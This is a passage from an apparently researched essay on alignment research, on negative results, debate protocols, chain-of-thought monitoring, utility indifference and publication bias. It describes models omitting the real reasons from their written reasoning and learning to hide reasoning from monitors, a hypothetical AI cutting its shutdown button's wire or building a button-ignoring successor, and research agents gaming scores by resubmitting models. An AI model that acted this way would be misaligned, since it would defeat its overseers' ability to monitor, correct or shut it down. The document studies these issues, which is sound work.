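The first attempts at debate training failed because the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, which the judge found convincing, and soon won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed this, but also left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. Someone who had stopped after the first attempts could reasonably have reported that debate training doesn't work. Kenton and colleagues still think that critics will probably exploit the judge by default.

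Human judges can be exploited too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or early repetition of a favorable point. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average trick would probably have a smaller effect. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used tricks, where the effects might cancel out.

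### New rules against obfuscation

None of these experiments solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues didn't find it a significant obstacle, but their debaters could settle disputes by quoting from the short story they were debating. The problem matters a great deal for more ambitious uses of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, lists the absence of obfuscated arguments as a necessary assumption.

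Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which changes who has to find the mistake. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% chance of being true. The prover can't tell which claim is false either, so it can't reliably pick a probability that is too low.

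Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and fixed.

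In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for every question instead of only on average. The second debater can dispute a subclaim or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses.

Suppose an AI says that a claim is true because most of 99 published papers support it. If it lists 66 supporting papers but there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, and checking ten at random has about a 96% chance of finding one. If it lists only 50, one wrong paper can overturn the majority, and ten checks may have only a 20% chance of finding it, so the new protocol rejects this second argument.

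Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving verdicts. This largely confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that debate can verify only small or robust arguments. Researchers now have a precise definition of robustness and a protocol that works for arguments that meet it. They don't yet know how many important questions have such arguments.

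### Reading a model's written reasoning

The verdict on written reasoning changed faster. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of example questions whose answer was always "(A)". The models often answered "(A)" to the next question too, and wrote a plausible justification that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Results like these made written reasoning look like a poor basis for safety monitoring.

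In July 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this conclusion didn't follow. When a model writes a justification for an answer it could have given anyway, it loses nothing by leaving out the real reason. But on a hard enough task it needs the text to work out the answer. A model can silently copy a hint that says the answer is C, but if the hint gives the answer as the result of a long calculation, the model probably has to write out the calculation, where a monitor can see it. When the researchers made hints harder to use in this way, the models' reasoning nearly always revealed them. The models could learn to hide their reasoning from a monitor, but only with substantial help.

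The early experiments were sound, but they tested whether a model's reasoning fully explains its answer. A monitor can be useful even when the explanation is incomplete, as long as seriously harmful behavior requires written planning.

In late 2026, written reasoning is one of the more useful sources of evidence about what a model is doing, but researchers don't treat it as generally reliable. It was the only source that kept working well when Cooney tested lie detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Google's accidental penalty showed how easily training can make written reasoning less informative. The positive verdict may not last either, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down.

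### Perceptrons

The best-known example of a supposedly premature verdict in AI is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that adds up weighted features of an image and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. Minsky and Papert proved, for example, that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of black pixels is odd unless at least one feature depends on all the pixels.

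The simplest case has two pixels, each with a value of 1 if it is black and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the perceptron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero and "no" otherwise. Outputting "yes" when exactly one pixel is black requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b must be above zero. Outputting "no" when neither or both are black requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so the same sum can't be above zero, and no choice of w₁, w₂ and b meets both requirements.

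A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one pixel is black, another detects whether both are, and the network outputs "yes" if only the first unit is active. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending their analysis to more layers would be "sterile", but they called this an intuitive judgment that researchers should test. Many readers nevertheless took the book to have shown that neural networks were a dead end. In the 1980s, researchers popularized an effective way to train networks with several layers.

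According to the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who in the 1990s studied the controversy over Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, researchers already knew that single-layer perceptrons were limited, but they had no good way to train deeper ones. Interest was already moving to other kinds of AI, so the book may have justified a decision that much of the field was already making. The book is usually said to have stopped neural network research for more than a decade, but some people kept working on neural networks throughout the 1970s.

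### An approach that hasn't come back

Utility indifference was an early attempt to build an AI that wouldn't resist being shut down. Stuart Armstrong proposed it around 2010, and Soares and colleagues analyzed it in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. The idea is to compensate the AI for whatever it would lose if somebody pressed the shutdown button:

value if the button is pressed = value of shutting down + θ

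Here θ is the expected value of continuing the job minus the expected value of shutting down. If the job is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0, then θ is 100, and the AI gets 100 either way, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the press.

But the AI also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose leaving the button's wire alone is worth 100 to the AI whether or not anybody presses the button, while cutting the wire and using the copper to do its job slightly better is worth 101. The AI then cuts the wire. For the same reason, it might build a second AI that ignores the button if that took slightly fewer resources. Soares and colleagues concluded that utility indifference didn't solve the problem.

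Later researchers borrowed parts of utility indifference, and Thornley's proposal also tries to remove an AI's preference about when it shuts down. But utility indifference has not returned as a full solution. Making the AI more capable wouldn't help, because it would only get better at finding reasons to disable its shutdown mechanism.

### Why revivals are easy to overestimate

Remembered cases can make premature verdicts seem more common than they are, because approaches that later succeed become better known than dead ends. People tell the story of neural networks because neural networks now matter, but few people outside the field have heard of utility indifference. Suppose researchers reject 100 approaches, ten of which would have worked, and later revive five of those ten. If people remember all five but only two of the 90 dead ends, then five of the seven remembered verdicts (71%)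 were wrong, compared with 10% of all verdicts.

The record can also undercount premature verdicts. The other five approaches would have worked, but they look the same as dead ends because nobody tried them again. For a fairer estimate, researchers could start with a complete list of verdicts from one time, such as ARC's on the 197 contest proposals, and retest a random sample.

### Signs that a verdict may not last

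A verdict is easier to reverse if it depends on what current models can do. GPT-4 failed as a debater partly because of its own limited abilities. The condition that Elasky and colleagues found also shows when to try again, because researchers can measure whether a new critic is better than the judge before running any debates.

A failure seen under only one protocol is weaker evidence against an approach than a failure seen under several. A word limit was enough to change the result of debate training. By contrast, obfuscated arguments appeared in both structured and free-form debates, and avoiding them required a new protocol and a restriction on which arguments count.

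A negative verdict based on a theorem depends on the theorem's assumptions. Minsky and Papert's results assumed a restricted kind of network. The new limit on debate assumes that a protocol can obtain only verdicts from humans, and Li and colleagues say researchers will have to relax this assumption to make further progress.

These signs are easier to see afterward. Every experiment uses particular models and a particular protocol, so an approach's defenders can always find something to change. The change has to come with a prediction that can fail. For example, Parrish and colleagues suggested in April 2022 that debate might need counterarguments, but when they added them six months later, debate still didn't help.

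## How are failures recorded, and who gets credit for them?

Retesting a representative sample of negative results requires a reasonably complete list of them, which most sciences don't have. Researchers are more likely to write up and publish results that support their hypothesis than results that don't, a tendency called publication bias. Anyone who relies on the published record will overestimate how often things work, and may repeat someone else's failure.

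### How much goes missing

Some psychology journals accept registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the methods before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

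Journals would have to be extremely selective to produce a gap that large just by rejecting negative results. If 44 of every 100 studies had positive results and journals published all 44, they could publish only about two of the other 56 and keep the positive share at about 96%. Some of the gap probably has other causes. Researchers can try different analyses until one gives a positive result, and they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

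Negative results often go unpublished in medicine, too. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of positive trials of antidepressants get published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of 100 trials were positive, journals would contain 49 positive and 24 negative trials, and a doctor who read them all would think about two-thirds had succeeded.

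Journals are only partly responsible for unpublished negative results, because researchers never submit many of them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results.

McGreivy and Hakim found a way to measure what machine learning researchers leave out of their published papers. They reviewed 82 papers on methods for solving fluid equations, of which 76 claimed to beat standard software and four reported doing worse. They compared the 76 with a random sample of 60 papers on a related method that researchers know is slower than standard software. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts compared the method's speed or computing needs with those of standard software. Only 8% of the abstracts in the second group did, and only 12%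 of the papers in that group made the comparison anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a gap that wide.

These percentages can't be applied directly to alignment, because many alignment researchers post their work on forums, where no reviewer can reject a post for having a disappointing result. But the researcher still has to decide to write the post, and the study Lee cites suggests that many failures are never written up.

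### Where alignment researchers write failures down

Some failures in alignment research appear in papers, like the theorems about contrast-consistent search. Others appear in forum posts, such as Redwood Research's correction of its claims about the injury classifier. Interpretability teams also publish informal updates on results too small or uncertain for a paper.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update while it was still trying to scale up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The update mixed early findings with replications and negative results. The team tried to say how confident it was in each result, and expected to be wrong about some.

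In one note, Google DeepMind's researchers report that ghost grads, a technique from Anthropic for reducing the number of latents that never activate, did worse than an older technique. They modified it until it was competitive, but still saw no compelling reason to switch to it. They also tried several of Anthropic's other recommendations and adopted one.

A finding that another lab's training trick is slightly worse than the usual one would be hard to turn into a conference paper, but somebody about to train an SAE would want to know it. Informal notes can also contain ideas that turn out to matter. The same update reports a test of replacing an SAE's encoder with a search for the best latents, an idea that Choi and colleagues later used successfully on synthetic data.

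Contest organizers can record failures too, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did for the ELK prize and again in 2023 for a much smaller contest about filling in missing entries in a matrix. ARC wanted an estimation method that would never give an impossible answer, however little information it had. For example, suppose three quantities X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, and X moves exactly with Y and Y exactly with Z, but nobody has compared X with Z. An estimator that fills the gap with zero, meaning no relationship, will calculate the variance of X − Y + Z as 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1, but a variance can't be negative.

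ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* describes useful submissions but no complete solution. ARC gave three partial prizes of $500 each and concluded mainly that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple answer. Eric Neyman had also proved that no fast estimator could meet both a related requirement and ARC's other requirements, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

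ARC responded by relaxing its goal. Instead of avoiding every impossible answer in advance, an estimator would only have to give a possible answer for a particular combination, such as X − Y + Z, once somebody had supplied a proof that the combination can't be negative. The contest had therefore helped change what ARC was looking for, even though nobody won it. How much weight that failure deserved as evidence depends on how many capable people tried, which ARC's account doesn't include.

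### MIRI's unpublished research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published much less about the program it gave up on in 2020. MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) gave some background on the program, which had begun in 2017, and explained why MIRI would share less of its research by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the policy, under which most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because others could see its consequences.

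As a result, outsiders could learn very little when the program failed. They knew its general aim but mostly didn't know which ideas MIRI had tried, how far each one got, or what stopped it, so they can't tell whether the failure is evidence against one team's work, a few methods, or the whole approach.

MIRI published other work in 2020, including Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *Infra-Bayesianism*. It was scaling back only the research directions it had begun in 2017, so its admission of failure doesn't apply to all its work.

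Keeping failures secret can lead other people to waste effort repeating them. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth trying, a secret program has ruled out 20 of them, and a new team picks five at random. The new team has about a 68% chance of repeating at least one of the failures. A list of the 20 would reduce this to zero, even if it didn't explain why they failed.

The usual argument for secrecy is that research on how to build safe AI can also help people build dangerous AI sooner. This argument is weaker for ideas that didn't work, though a failed idea may still contain something that helps people build dangerous AI. MIRI's rule also made releasing failures especially hard to justify. Somebody who wanted to release a result would usually need to name a specific benefit, but a report of a failed approach helps those who would otherwise have tried it, and nobody knows who they are.

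Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was still unusually frank in announcing the failure, since an organization can drop an unpublished program without telling anybody.

### Prizes and prestige

Alignment organizations have offered money for work that might not succeed. ARC's ELK prize, for example, went to proposals that didn't solve the problem. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and was meant to encourage better alignment work in general. LessWrong's article on it gives a total of $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and then 10, and the organizers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

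Researchers sometimes earn prestige by showing that existing methods don't work. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues won an award for a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. They found that many algorithms from the previous six years were not the improvements their designers had claimed.

But *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that most critics get far less recognition than the people they criticize. A well-known critique of one paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original. Another paper, on representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. A reader would have to piece this together from comments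 scattered across the internet.

Critics can submit their work to the main track of a conference, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the reviewers there often don't care about the criticized paper and occasionally have a connection to it. They propose a separate track with its own standards. A critique would have to address a paper's central claims, and its findings would have to matter to other researchers. The original paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the two papers so that readers of one could find the other.

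NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted their position paper in 2025. The following year it made two narrower changes. It began letting authors submit main-track papers as "Negative Results" contributions (NeurIPS, 2026), and it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small experiment, an official track. The challenge's organizers write that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026).

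Researchers can also present failures at workshops. I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), a series devoted to negative results, met in 2026 at another large conference, ICLR, and listed alignment among its topics. These are the main differences between the three:

| Venue in 2026 | What a submission needs | What the author gets |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | A surprising negative result on an important question, with an analysis | A full conference paper |
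| NeurIPS reproducibility track | A careful study of whether published claims hold up, whatever the outcome | A journal paper and a presentation at NeurIPS |
| ICBINB workshop | A solution from earlier work, what went wrong and an investigation of why | A short workshop paper and a chance at two awards |

ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* describe two awards, one for the most surprising negative result and one for the best explained. In 2026, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invited authors to nominate the paper that had reported the original positive result, so that the workshop could hold joint discussions. That seems a good way to find out whether a method failed or somebody used it badly.

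The new NeurIPS reproducibility track might not accept a careful retest of a claim from an alignment forum, because the *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) asks for studies of claims published in top machine learning conferences and journals since 2025. NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment, and the 2026 conference opens on December 6, so it is too early to know whether the track will change what people work on.

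*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, a 2024 position paper, mentions an online journal for negative results that had seen little activity in recent years. Giving people somewhere to publish failures doesn't help much if they have no reason to write them up.

### What is known about careers

There is little systematic evidence about whether publishing failures hurts a researcher's career. Schaeffer and colleagues say they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques is scarce. They write from experience that junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous lab's work can face unfair criticism and come to doubt themselves.

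They also describe a researcher who found that the designers of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher explained this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, and later said the research community wouldn't have valued one.

McGreivy and Hakim add that academic careers and well-paid industry jobs in their field depend on the belief that machine learning will be useful for science. A researcher who publishes evidence against that belief may undermine the case for their own job. Lee argues that new venues won't remove the pressure to report successes unless hiring and promotion committees also give credit for failures.

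All this is plausible, but it comes mainly from people who want to change the system, and none of them compares the careers of researchers who published failures with those of similar researchers who didn't. In alignment, some of the most prominent admissions of failure came from established teams at Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and MIRI. Such a team can probably admit that its project didn't work more easily than a student with only one project to show an employer, but this is a guess about incentives and could be wrong in a field that values candor.

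### The case against rewarding failure

If a funder paid for each failed method, the easiest way to earn money would be to try methods unlikely to work and give up on them quickly. Lee wants more failures published, but warns that many careless reports could be worse than the current lack of published failures. For example, an inconclusive preliminary experiment may reflect only how somebody wrote the code.

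A negative result can be sound without being useful. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines give the example of proving that a linear classifier can't separate two groups divided by a curved boundary. The result is rigorous and important, but every expert already knows it. The guidelines also reject results about things few people would need or want.

Rewarding critics can also give them a reason to attack good work. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that reported breaking a defense against adversarial examples, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Anyone who had dropped the defense after the first report would have been relying on flawed experiments.

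The NeurIPS requirement that a negative result be surprising makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose researchers correctly believe that 90 of 100 methods work, and a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Nine of the ten methods that don't work will fail the test, but so will nine of the 90 that do. Half of the surprising failures will therefore be false. NeurIPS thus has good reason to demand more than the observation that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. In its guidelines, it asks for a deeper analysis through careful experiments, proofs or both, though authors don't need to offer a solution.

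The requirement that negative results be surprising excludes many failures worth recording. Most entries in the ELK contest used ideas that ARC had already considered. A paper explaining why those ideas fail would surprise nobody at ARC, but it could have saved the entrants a lot of time.

### Telling useful failures from useless ones

Lee divides failures into three types: investigations with a flawed method, such as too small a sample; sound experiments that found no effect; and cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. Lee thinks sound experiments with negative results are almost always worth reporting, but flawed ones only if other people are likely to make the same mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether researchers can apply these categories consistently.

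Many alignment failures would belong in the third category. Redwood's team could list several possible reasons its adversarial training failed, but hadn't tested which was responsible. In its call for papers, ICBINB tries to move results out of this category by asking authors to investigate the cause. It also asks them to report the size of the shortfall, the uncertainty in their measurements and the amount of computing they used, which lets readers judge how hard they tried. Two-page submissions don't have to include all of this.

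Reviewers assess a registered report before the results are known, so they have to decide whether the question is worth answering whatever the outcome. This should exclude both easy targets and results nobody needs. Researchers also have to choose their baseline and measure of success before they know which choices would make their work look good. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine learning journals and conferences accept registered reports and guarantee publication as long as the researchers carry out their plan.

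The format would suit some alignment research well. Researchers testing whether debate helps a judge could agree on the questions, the judges and the comparison in advance. It would poorly suit ARC's kind of work, where a proposal may last an afternoon before somebody finds a counterexample, and exploratory projects that change direction every week. Requiring a registered plan for such work would probably mean that less of it gets done.

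### What a record is worth when attempts are cheap

Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make sense, because finding out whether somebody had already tried an idea often took more effort than trying it again. Language models can now search huge numbers of reports quickly, so Lee concludes that failures have become worth writing up.

But AI is also making it much easier to try things again. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the study in which AI systems beat experienced researchers, covers 1,601 methods. Five AI agents worked in parallel on one type of failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each agent repeatedly read what the others had tried, chose a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

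Each agent's use of the underlying AI model cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, or about $6 for each of the roughly 150 methods scored per type of failure, not counting the computing time for training. A person who spent the full eight hours on an idea would earn $1,200. Learning that one method had failed would save the next team of agents very little.

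Chen and colleagues kept a detailed record. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for trying it. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result. This is close to preregistration, although the agent chose each new method after seeing the results of earlier ones. A shared forum displayed every result along with the code.

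To test whether the forum helped, the researchers removed it in one run on flattery. Without it, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when they had it. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the difference could be chance. The forum also contained successes, and the agents may have gained more from copying good methods than from avoiding bad ones, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

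The full record is more valuable than any single entry. Because it includes the unsuccessful attempts, Chen and colleagues could check which features of a method went with better scores, which they couldn't have done with only the ten winning methods. More complicated methods seemed to do better, but mostly because agents tried them later in a run. Among methods from the same stage, the relationship weakened or reversed. Larger training sets didn't help either.

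A complete record also shows how much luck may have contributed to a success. The researchers caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical submissions will average about 3 points above the model's true score. Someone who saw only the best score would think the model had improved. This is publication bias inside a single project, and it gets worse when attempts are easy to make. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even their legitimate results are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy scores.

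The agents also explored less widely than the number of methods suggests. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. Hundreds of failures by agents with the same habits would be little evidence about ideas none of them tried. When the researchers required two additional agents to propose more novel methods, they scored as well or better on the main benchmarks, but in a broader audit one did much better and the other worse.

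All of this applies to problems that researchers can already measure in a short experiment. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time. Each experiment could then require many long runs, so a record of what didn't work would save much more. They suggest training a system to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, which would require examples of failures as well as successes. There is some evidence from chemistry that including failures can help. Lee cites a study in which adding failed reactions to a language model's training data made it better at predicting the outcomes of other reactions.
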